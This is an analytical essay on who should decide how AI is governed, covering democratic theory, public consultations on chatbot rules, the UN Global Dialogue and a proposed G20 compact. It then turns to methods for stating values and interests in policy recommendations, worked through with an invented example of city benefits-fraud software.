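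Part of the difficulty comes from seeking one electorate for every decision. Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* distinguishes between the people and places a decision applies to, the people entitled to make it, and the issues on the agenda. Nigerian users could therefore help decide what medical advice the model gives in Nigeria without voting on the company's salaries. The villager's case is harder to divide this way, because a decision to release a dangerous model applies to every country at once.

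### Erman and Furendal's conditions

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, start from the all-affected side. Across several papers they set conditions that global AI governance should meet:

- **The people whom AI affects choose the goals.** In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they object to judging governance only by its results, because that overlooks who set the agenda.
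- **Those who decide for others have authority from them.** People can give it directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or an elected body can delegate it.
- **Fairness covers the distribution of AI's benefits and burdens.** Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that rules for AI systems alone are not enough, and that a range of basic institutions must play a part.
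- **The rules are legally robust.** Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, compare voluntary guidelines with binding law and conclude that strong legal frameworks are essential.

An AI company that surveys a million users and does exactly what most of them want still fails the second condition, because it appointed itself and can stop listening next year. Erman and Furendal accept that such a company might be an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as openness and accountability, but it would not be a "democratic agent", which has authority to decide on other people's behalf. Non-state bodies can gain that authority, as the International Committee of the Red Cross did when governments gave it a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor the laws of war.

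A vote alone would not be enough either. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes access to political power, which lets people influence decisions, from the exercise of that power, which has to be effective, transparent and accountable. If every country banned AI-controlled nuclear weapons by referendum but nobody could inspect the weapons, people would have influenced the decision, but the ban would have little effect.

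Congress wouldn't meet these conditions for the shopkeeper in Lagos any more than the company would, because its authority comes only from American voters. A treaty between democracies would come closer, but the countries might take years to agree on its rules, and people in undemocratic countries would still have no representative. Although almost every institution fails the conditions, which a critic could say limits their use in choosing one now, they still allow comparisons. An elected parliament has authority from some of the people its decisions affect, while a company board has it from none of them.

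### Himmelreich's case against "democratising AI"

Johannes Himmelreich thinks that involving more people in more decisions would be a mistake, and he makes five objections to it in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022).

He argues that the demand for broad participation is weakly grounded because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy. A film recommender doesn't order anyone to watch anything, so it doesn't need the public authority that judges need to jail people. He also considers broad participation redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. For example, a benefits office that uses AI already answers to a minister, the courts and a data protection regulator.

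Participation also takes time and money, which can itself lead to injustice. If a city used 30 AI systems and asked 100 residents to spend ten hours on each, that would take 30,000 hours. Paying the residents $20 an hour would cost $600,000, enough to hire ten inspectors at $60,000 each. If the city didn't pay them, retired professionals could attend more easily than cleaners who work nights.

Himmelreich's fourth objection is that the demand is morally short-sighted and creates its own oversights. A panel of local residents might spend a day discussing how a chatbot should talk to users and never consider the workers abroad who labelled its training data. Finally, he thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. An underpaid data labeller needs higher pay and a way to enforce her rights, which a seat on a panel may not give her.

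He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This is a good reason not to hold a public consultation on every piece of software. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken.

The charge of redundancy is much stronger for a national benefits office than for a model with users in every country. A benefits claimant can complain to officials her own government controls, but the shopkeeper in Lagos has no government agency of her own with authority over the company's headquarters, and improving the American civil service would not give her one.

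### The power to object afterwards

People can influence a decision by taking part in it or by challenging it later. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that public participation needs such challenges as a safeguard. They say that nobody can settle in advance what "the public interest" requires, and that an organisation that consults the public can leave out people or subjects.

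Voting is one source of exclusion. If 95% of users never suffer harassment, they may rank protection from it below faster answers, though all of them have an interest in not being harassed. Some designers recommend quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel by casting several votes on one issue, with each extra vote using more of their budget than the last. Cohen and Suzor reply that this doesn't restrain a majority that strongly opposes equality.

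Participants in a discussion may agree only because some people kept quiet or were never invited. A company can also let the public discuss its chatbot's tone while keeping the release date off the agenda. Interviews that Cohen and Suzor cite suggest that commercial AI laboratories mostly hold quick consultations on narrow questions and seldom ask the public which problems to work on.

Suppose a company stops its assistant from giving any advice on medicine doses, to avoid lawsuits in rich countries. Patients in rural Kenya who have no doctor nearby want the advice back. Cohen and Suzor's three conditions for contesting a decision would apply as follows:

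1. *The ability to organise.* One patient's complaint is easy to ignore, so patients need an association with money and some official way to bring a joint complaint.
2. *Separation of powers.* Someone other than the managers who made the rule must be able to hear the complaint and overrule them.
3. *Independent information.* The association needs data on how often the assistant refuses and what happens to patients afterwards, from a source the company doesn't control.

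Separating powers inside a company is difficult. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A regulator or court with its own budget would be harder to override.

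The right to object also has drawbacks. If any group could suspend any rule by filing a complaint, a company might be unable to stop its model from explaining how to make a poison until the complaint was resolved. Cohen and Suzor accept that the right amount of contestation depends on the system and its use. For example, the company could keep an urgent safety rule in force during an appeal but suspend a rule that only saves it money.

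### What happened when organisations asked the public

Several organisations have let members of the public help write rules for AI. In most of these trials the organiser could ignore the result.

| Trial | Who took part | What they supported | What changed | Who had the final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Principles for a chatbot | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | Anthropic |
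| Collective dialogues with an OpenAI grant, 2023 | More than 1,500 Americans | Guidelines on medical advice, vaccines and wars | Nothing automatically | OpenAI |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, after text messages to 200,000 | Stricter duties for platforms that carry fraudulent advertisements | Parliament passed a law on the subject within four months | Taiwan's parliament |
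| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Preferred answers to sensitive questions | Some of the wording of the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Stanford's forum on AI agents, 2025 | Members of the public in the United States and India | More caution with high-stakes tasks than with routine ones | No binding rule | The participating companies |

The best-documented trial is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution", a written set of principles. The researchers recruited Americans who roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on other people's proposals.

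The software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that had broad support in both. They then removed duplicates and rewrote the rest in the format needed for training. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

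A model trained on the public's principles was about as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of Claude 3, which it released in 2024. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

Keeping only the statements that both groups supported also removed one that would have put marginalised communities' needs first and another that would have put individual liberty before collective welfare. People with different normative frameworks disagree about such questions, so the public settled the easier ones and Anthropic's choices still governed the rest.

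In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods. One team, led by Andrew Konya, had Americans discuss draft policies online and used AI to find points of agreement. The resulting guidelines won 75% to 81% support overall, and at least 70% among both Democrats and Republicans. The team estimated that a full process would take two weeks and cost about $10,000, so expense is a weak reason not to consult people. But OpenAI had not promised to adopt the guidelines.

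In 2025 OpenAI asked people to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and held back others.

High agreement can make the public look more powerful than it is. Suppose a company and the public agree on 90 of 100 rules, and the company gives way on four of the other ten. The final text matches the public's wishes on 94 rules, but consultation changed only four. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) treats Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's similar forums as promising first steps and proposes milestones for going further. An obvious milestone would be for a company to commit to the result before knowing what it is.

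Taiwan's assembly had a more accountable organiser. The digital ministry invited randomly chosen people to discuss deepfake advertisements, in which criminals use AI to imitate celebrities and sell false investments. Most participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and take responsibility for fraud. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law, though it might have done so without the assembly because the problem was already notorious. Voters who disliked the law could remove the politicians who passed it, whereas ChatGPT's users cannot remove OpenAI's directors.

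### The UN's first Global Dialogue

Governments are also dividing decisions about AI among themselves. The most inclusive forum is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, including company staff, academics and campaigners. The UN promised on its page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that governance would reflect the priorities of "all nations, not just the most technologically advanced".

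The Dialogue can discuss AI but can't bind anyone, and governments are also free to ignore the advice of a separate UN scientific panel. That panel, made up of 40 independent experts, presented a report on AI's opportunities and risks, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

According to three contributors to the blog EJIL: Talk!, the governments' statements show that countries are divided over the need for a rights-based approach. They report that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights in theirs.

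Leaving out a term is weak evidence of opposing it, though. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed safeguarding human rights among the themes that participants stressed. The Group of 77 has to find wording that more than 130 governments can accept, so it may have left the term out only because its members disagree. The statements are better evidence of priorities, and the most common priority was access to AI and the means to govern it.

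Campaigners also spoke at the meeting. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, said he felt "a bit uneasy". He argued that AI's development is not inevitable and that governments were rushing into new arrangements before they had got digital governance right (APC, 2026). Others at the meeting, such as the Global South networks, came to demand binding rules.

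The Dialogue represents states more equally than people, because at the UN Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same formal standing as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Including every country also makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that a forum of all countries may agree only on the minimum that all of them can accept. The two chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, and their successors are expected to work towards common understandings at the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

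### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a smaller group to agree on safety sooner. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
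- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This clearly rejects rule by companies, but it fits the G20 badly because two members, China and Saudi Arabia, have no nationally elected government. By Erman and Furendal's standard, those governments would sign without their citizens' authority, yet a compact without China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Burnham could defend including them by arguing that preventing a catastrophe matters more than democratic procedure. That argument is reasonable, but it judges the compact by its outcome.

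The guardrails do not mention human rights or the distribution of AI's profits, and their "we" is as ambiguous as the "ours" in the King's remarks on the Dumfries House Principles. A government that used AI to track dissidents could meet the first guardrail, because the system would be doing what its operators wanted. The compact's narrow content may help it succeed, since countries that disagree about rights can still fear losing control of AI. Even so, the Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles.

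A smaller forum also leaves people out. Bangladesh, Pakistan and Vietnam together have more than 500 million people, but none is a G20 member. If the danger is that AI escapes human control, their people face it as much as people in G20 countries do. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham thinks even waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. A universal negotiation is therefore unlikely to satisfy him, though the G20 could later invite other countries to join or amend the text.

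Britain could make its own AI law while it seeks international agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants agreement first, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. Common rules would make it harder for companies to avoid British ones by moving abroad. But waiting for them lets foreign governments, which British voters can't remove, influence when those voters are protected.

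Whoever writes the first draft may have a large influence on the final framework. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before announcing the plan, and intended to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI soon after. He has good reason to ask them what their models can do. But if they also help choose which risks the standards cover, other governments will negotiate over an agenda that British officials and three companies have already shaped.

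## How to state values and interests in a recommendation

British officials and a few companies may settle much of the Manchester Compact before other governments see a draft. Those governments could judge the draft more easily if its writers said whose interests they had counted, what they had treated as harm, and who would profit. Analysts have several methods for stating this.

An invented example shows how the methods work. A consultant advises a city to buy AI software that looks for fraud in benefit claims. The software would cost $2 million a year and recover $5 million that the city now loses to fraud. It would also freeze the payments of 600 honest households for six weeks each. The consultant concludes, "The city should buy the software because it will save $3 million a year."

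### Writing out the premises

To find the value judgements behind a sentence like this, an analyst can take the following steps:

1. List the facts that support the recommendation.
2. Imagine a reader who accepts all of them and still says no, and write down what she values differently.
3. Turn each difference into a premise, and check that the premises cover scope, measure of benefit, weighting rule, baseline and decider.
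4. Mark each premise as a limit that nobody may cross or a goal to weigh against other goals.
5. Cross out each premise in turn, and keep the ones without which the recommendation no longer follows.

The consultant would find at least two premises. One is that saving $3 million a year matters more than sparing 600 households six weeks without income. The other is that the right comparison is with the present system, not with hiring more investigators. A councillor could then dispute either premise without questioning the arithmetic.

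The fourth step uses the distinction between norms and values. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) models norms as conditions that conduct either meets or violates, and values as goals that conduct promotes more or less. Suppose the council wants a person to review each case before the city freezes a payment. If the council treats this as a norm, the city has to hire enough reviewers whatever they cost, but if it treats it as a value, an official could skip the reviews in a busy month. Sileno and Zurek add that a strict norm can rule out very valuable options, so someone has to keep checking that it still serves its purpose.

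Analysts who compare many policies often express their premises as numbers. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present software that scores the text of AI policies on safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They describe the value choices they made in selecting topics, weighting the parts of each topic, and deciding what to measure. They chose to measure a policy's wording, not its results. They picked the five topics from a list of ten and left out copyright, among others, so a bill gets no separate score for protecting writers.

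Small changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. Within safety, Carvão and colleagues give testing a weight of 25% and whistleblower protection 10%. Suppose one bill scores 80 on testing and 40 on whistleblower protection, another scores 60 and 85, and they are equal on everything else. The first bill leads by 24 points to 23.5 on these two parts. If the weight on whistleblower protection rose to 12%, with the extra 2% taken from a part on which the bills are equal, the second would lead by 25.2 to 24.8.

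Carvão and colleagues publish their code so that critics can substitute other weights. But the 24 experts they interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. An analyst who publishes weights should therefore also show which rankings change when the weights do, since a councillor may have no opinion on whether a weight should be 10% or 12% but a firm one on which bill should win.

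### A table of gains and losses

The analyst next lists everyone the policy affects, including people who took no part in the discussion. She compares each party's situation with the same baseline, in money where possible and otherwise in words, and notes how each party could object.

| Party | Change compared with the present system | How they could object |
|---|---|---|
| City taxpayers | $3 million a year saved | By voting in city elections |
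| The software company | $2 million a year in fees | Through its contract and its lobbyists |
| 600 honest households | $1,500 each, six weeks late | By appealing, if they find out why the money stopped |
| Their children and landlords | Missed meals and late rent | They have no formal way |
| People who commit fraud | $5 million a year lost | By appealing |

If the city eventually pays the 600 households in full, an accountant would record no loss for them. Welfare weights, which value a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person, wouldn't change this, because any weight multiplied by a loss of zero is zero. The harm appears only if someone writes down that families missed meals or fell behind on rent.

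The last row involves a choice about whose interests to count. An economist who counted the fraudsters' interests would treat the $5 million as a transfer from them to taxpayers. If the company spends its whole fee on running the software, everyone together then loses $2 million a year instead of gaining $3 million. The $3 million figure depends on refusing to count the proceeds of fraud, as most people would and the consultant probably did.

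### Value-sensitive design

The consultant can fill in much of the table without leaving the office. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the 1990s, requires designers to ask the people concerned. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), a paper on AI in spiritual life, describes how it combines conceptual, empirical and technical work. For the benefits software, the steps might be:

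1. *Conceptual.* The designers list the people who will use the software, such as caseworkers, and those it will affect indirectly, such as claimants and their children. They note what each group values and where those values conflict.
2. *Empirical.* They interview both groups. Claimants might say that they mind a check much less than losing their money before anyone has asked them a question.
3. *Technical.* They change the design, so that a high score triggers a letter asking for documents while payments continue.
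4. *Repetition.* They go back to the claimants to find out whether the letters make sense, and revise the design again.

*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) used the conceptual step in a similar way. It separated people who use AI design tools from people whom the resulting designs may affect later, and listed possible conflicts between their values. It used the list to decide what to ask in interviews, not as evidence of what anyone valued. This is a sensible precaution because critics of early value-sensitive design argued that values depend on context and that researchers' lists can miss them.

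Value-sensitive design is a good way to discover interests, but it can't replace the written premises. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits's objection that the method cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences". If most caseworkers and claimants in a workshop wanted the software to treat recent immigrants as more suspicious, the designers would have recorded a shared preference for discrimination. To reject it, they would need an explicit ethical framework, such as human rights.

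### Data interest analysis

In *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence*, Hasselbalch (2021) examines conflicts over the data inside an AI system. A data interest is a motive designers build into the way a system collects, arranges or reveals data. She derived five themes from the metaphors for data in the European expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. One of her examples is an AI dashboard for welfare officials, so her questions fit the city's software well.

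| Theme | What to ask | Possible answers for the benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| Data as resource | Who provides the data, who wants it, and how do individuals benefit? | Claimants provide it. The company may want it to improve products it sells to other cities |
| Data as power | Whom does access to the data strengthen or weaken? | Caseworkers can act on a score that claimants can't question |
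| Data as regulator | Does the design serve the law's purpose or barely comply? | A privacy notice on page 12 of a form may be legal, but few claimants will read it |
| Data as eyes | Who can see what the system is doing? | Caseworkers have a dashboard. Claimants could have one too, and correct mistakes |
| Data as risk | Who could come to harm, and who wants to prevent which risk? | The city worries about missed fraud, and claimants about frozen payments |

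The questions can reveal a conflict that a product's makers overlooked. Hasselbalch describes Predictim, an app that scanned babysitters' social media posts and gave parents a personality report with a risk score. Only the parents could see the report, so a babysitter could lose work because of it and have no way to correct it. Facebook and Twitter, which had their own interest in the data, banned the app.

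Her method also settles conflicts by putting the individual human being's interest before commercial, state and even scientific interests. This rule works well against a company that wants to resell claimants' data. It is less helpful when people are on both sides, as claimants and taxpayers are here. It could also block a study of child poverty that needs the same data and might help claimants' children. A user of the five themes should therefore state this rule as a premise or replace it with another.

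Analysts can study a policy in the same way as a product. In *Culture by design*, Hasselbalch (2020) examined how European officials developed their agenda for "trustworthy AI" in 2018 and 2019. The officials presented human-centred values as Europe's "third way" in a race with the United States and China, and one press release stressed AI's role in "boosting European competitiveness". These values may have been sincere, but they also served European companies that hoped to sell trustworthiness as an advantage.

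### Official impact assessments

Governments have made some of these methods compulsory. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) mentions two examples, the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act and the algorithmic impact assessment that Canada pioneered for its government agencies. The EU's version requires a public body that plans to use a high-risk system to describe who it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and how anyone can complain.

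In Canada, officials answer a questionnaire about an automated system, and the resulting score puts it at one of four levels. A score of 55% puts it at the third level, where a person must make the final decision. But if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, it may deduct 15% from the score. The system then drops to the second level, where it can make the final decision itself. Whoever wrote that formula made a value judgement that good enough precautions can replace a human decision-maker in some cases. Many claimants would dispute that judgement, and it is easy to miss in a scoring rule.

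A score also needs to specify what is at risk. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that risk-based regulation can leave open "risk to what values". If the city's auditors rate the fraud software as low-risk, they may mean that it seldom misses a fraud or that it seldom harms an honest family, and it could easily do one but not the other. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make the values in a system's design explicit, involve the people it affects throughout, and evaluate its effects on them as well as its technical performance.

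A city without such a law could run its own assessment in five steps:

1. Describe the decision that the software will make, along with at least one alternative, such as hiring investigators.
2. Name the groups it affects and estimate the benefit and harm to each.
3. Say which harms no saving could justify.
4. Publish the draft and reply to claimants' comments.
5. Name an official who can stop the project, and set a date to compare the forecasts with the results.

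### Funding and conflicts of interest

The people who carry out these assessments have interests of their own. A good disclosure states who paid for the work, whether the funder could change it, where else the authors earn money, and whether they belong to any organisation the recommendation affects. It also states which conclusion each interest favours. Authors often leave this out. The city's consultant might write, "The software company paid us $80,000 for other work last year. It will earn $2 million a year if the city follows our advice. It did not see this report before publication."

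Some disclosures help readers see which claims to treat with care. Hasselbalch illustrates her method with a technical standard for personal AI assistants, and says in a note that she is vice chair of the group writing it. Mulligan and Bamberger praise the Biden administration's AI policies, and they disclose on their first page that Mulligan worked on technology policy in that White House. Carvão and colleagues report that Carvão is a former IBM executive who advises technology start-ups. A reader might look for a second opinion on the standard or the policies, though these disclosures don't show that the conclusions are wrong.

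Authors can also disclose intellectual influences. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) acknowledges the fellowship that funded its author and about two dozen people who shaped the author's views, including academics and people from AI companies. In *Rigor in AI* (2025), Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues recommend "positionality statements", in which researchers describe how their background and beliefs may have influenced their work. They argue that undisclosed value judgements are especially misleading when researchers treat them as neutral.

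The paper's own positionality statement describes the debates that prompted the paper and lists the authors' disciplines, from computer systems to philosophy. It doesn't discuss their employers, although the list of names at the top shows that half of the ten authors work at Microsoft or the AI company Hugging Face. A reader who wants to know who gains from a recommendation would usually learn more from the authors' employers than from their disciplines.

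### A conclusion that lost its condition

Readers can use a result in ways its author did not intend, even when the author states the framework clearly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligent AI. In the section "Evaluative framework", he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. He leaves the view that also counts possible future generations for later work.

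His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives to only 60 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

Bostrom also shows how other value choices affect when to launch AI if waiting makes it safer. In his basic model, people should wait longer if they discount future years or are reluctant to gamble the years they already have. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He notes that counting future generations could justify very long delays, and that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy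 by itself.

Readers still took the conclusion without its condition. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, described *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism. On LessWrong, one commenter predicted that people would cite the paper informally as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he did not claim the person-affecting view was correct and would not endorse it all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a better view.

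The paper's wording made this confusion more likely. The first sentence of the abstract compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, without qualification. The premise, a person-affecting view, appears only in the second sentence, so anyone who quotes the first alone leaves it out.

### A worked sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one assumption at a time to find out which ones the verdict depends on. Analysts often do this with factual assumptions, but it works for values too. In an example with invented numbers, a proposed rule would delay a powerful AI system. Because cures would arrive later, 1 million more people would die. The delay would also cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

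- Counting the 8 billion people now alive, the rule saves 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives. That is fewer than 1 million, so the rule fails.
- Adding 8 billion future people at half weight saves another 8 billion × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 400,000. The total is 1.2 million, so the rule passes.

The analyst can then vary the forecast as well.

| Cut in extinction risk, in percentage points | Lives saved, counting living people only | Lives saved, adding future people at half weight | Does the choice of values matter? |
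|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400,000 | 600,000 | No, the rule fails either way |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | 1.2 million | Yes |
| 0.02 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | No, the rule passes either way |

The two sides disagree only if the cut in risk is between about 0.0083 and 0.0125 percentage points. Outside that range, they don't need to resolve their disagreement about future people to make this decision. Within it, more research on the size of the risk may not settle the dispute.

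It also matters whether benefit is measured in lives or in years of life. Suppose an earlier cure would give each of the 1 million patients ten more years, while each person killed in an extinction would lose 40. Among people now alive, the delay would lose 10 million years of life and save 800,000 × 40 = 32 million. So someone who gives no weight to future people could still support the rule if she counts years instead of lives.

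A typical version of the recommendation would read, "Governments should delay the system, because the delay would save more lives than it costs." A more honest version might be:

> We recommend the delay because we count 8 billion future people at half weight as well as the 8 billion people now alive. On that basis, it saves 1.2 million expected lives, while 1 million patients would die waiting for cures. If you count only living people, it saves 800,000 expected lives, and we would recommend against it unless you expect it to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points or you count years of life instead of lives.

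Putting the condition in the first sentence makes it harder to quote the conclusion without it. The new version still doesn't justify the half weight, which the authors would have to defend separately. But a patients' group that opposes the rule would now know which premise to dispute.

### When vagueness holds a coalition together

One objection to stating values openly is that people can often agree on a policy only if nobody asks them why. Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorised". Suppose one councillor opposes the fraud software to protect investigators' jobs, and another opposes it to protect claimants' privacy. They could easily vote together against it, but might never agree on a joint statement of values.

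They don't need a joint statement, however. They could pass the same motion and publish separate reasons. Voters would then know what to expect if the company offered a new version that kept every investigator but collected more personal data. The first councillor would probably accept it, and the second would not.

But the company could read the two statements and design that offer. Openness can therefore weaken a coalition, so the councillors have a fair reason to keep quiet until the vote. They have less reason afterwards, because the decision affects other people, who may need to know why the council made it.

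### Stated values that disguise real ones

A company can also publish admirable values and act on different ones. Mulligan and Bamberger warn that private governance can produce "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make a company look legitimate without doing much for the public. A written framework could become such a structure.

Specific values are easier to check than vague ones. Suppose a city announces that wrongly freezing one honest household's payments is as bad as missing two frauds. At its present setting, its fraud-detection software catches 1,000 frauds a year and wrongly freezes 600 households. At a more cautious setting, it would catch 800 and wrongly freeze 200. The change would miss 200 more frauds but prevent 400 wrongful freezes, which by the city's stated values are as bad as 800 missed frauds. If the city keeps the present setting, it is acting as if a wrongful freeze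 were at most half as bad as a missed fraud. A journalist could work this out without knowing what any official privately thinks, but not if the city had promised only to "balance fairness and efficiency".

Disclosing a financial interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not enough. Some advisers may have felt that disclosing the conflict entitled them to exaggerate.

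An experiment with coins is a good reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest solves the problem, though its result may not apply to policy experts, who have reputations to protect. Where possible, the city should hire a consultant the company has never paid.

### Disclosure without power

The strongest evidence against relying on explicitness concerns people who learn about a problem but can't do anything about it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. The paper tests whether a rule identifies the people AI affects and the harm to watch for, and whether it gives those people a place to complain and an official with the power to correct mistakes.

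A rule that only identifies the people affected and the harms helps the government see what it is doing. To challenge a decision, people also need the rule to say where they can complain and which official is responsible. Gaikwad and colleagues call North Carolina's approach "visibility-first governance". The state must already keep track of its own AI systems, but AI-specific ways to challenge and correct decisions are still only advisory. Its framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but also says that it creates no enforceable right. The state has named officials and set dates for the missing protections, so the gap may be temporary.

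Gaikwad and colleagues describe a similar pattern elsewhere. Since December 2020, US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of the AI they use. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. A claimant may therefore have a right to appeal a decision without knowing that AI played a part in it. They also cite a study which found that Canada's public register of government AI made the systems visible without letting people contest them.

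Disclosure could leave weaker parties worse off. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that inventories and public plans may build trust before anyone has a binding way to complain. They call this "legitimacy before protection". Companies also have staff to read a 300-page assessment and lobby over it, and a claimant working two jobs has no such help.

This objection is right about disclosure alone, but it is a reason to add rights to disclosure rather than abandon it. A claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her, or that the city accepted 600 wrongful freezes in exchange for $3 million, has little to put in an appeal. The city could make its statement useful to her by giving her a right to enforce it. If the city promised that a person would review every case, she should be able to get her payments restored when nobody reviewed hers. The city could also pay for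 an adviser to help claimants use that right.

### When silence is defensible

Analysts don't need to state their values every time. An engineer who recommends fixing a fault that sends ambulances to the wrong address can leave out the premise that patients' lives matter, because nobody disputes it. More generally, if the sensitivity analysis shows the same verdict for every value that people seriously hold, as it did in the table when the delay cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, a short note saying so is enough.

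Negotiators can reasonably keep their reasons private until they reach a deal, especially if an opponent would use those reasons to split their coalition. Authors also shouldn't have to reveal personal details, such as their religion or health, to publish a recommendation, and doing so may endanger a civil servant under a repressive government. They can state the premise their argument needs without explaining how they came to believe it.

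The need to keep facts secret rarely justifies keeping values secret too. The police may have to hide how their software detects a bomb plot, but they can still say how many innocent people they are willing to stop to prevent an attack. Leaving values unstated is hardest to defend when a different value would reverse the recommendation and the people who would lose had no part in the decision. The consultant's advice meets both conditions, because a council that cared more about the 600 households might reject the software, and nobody had asked those households.
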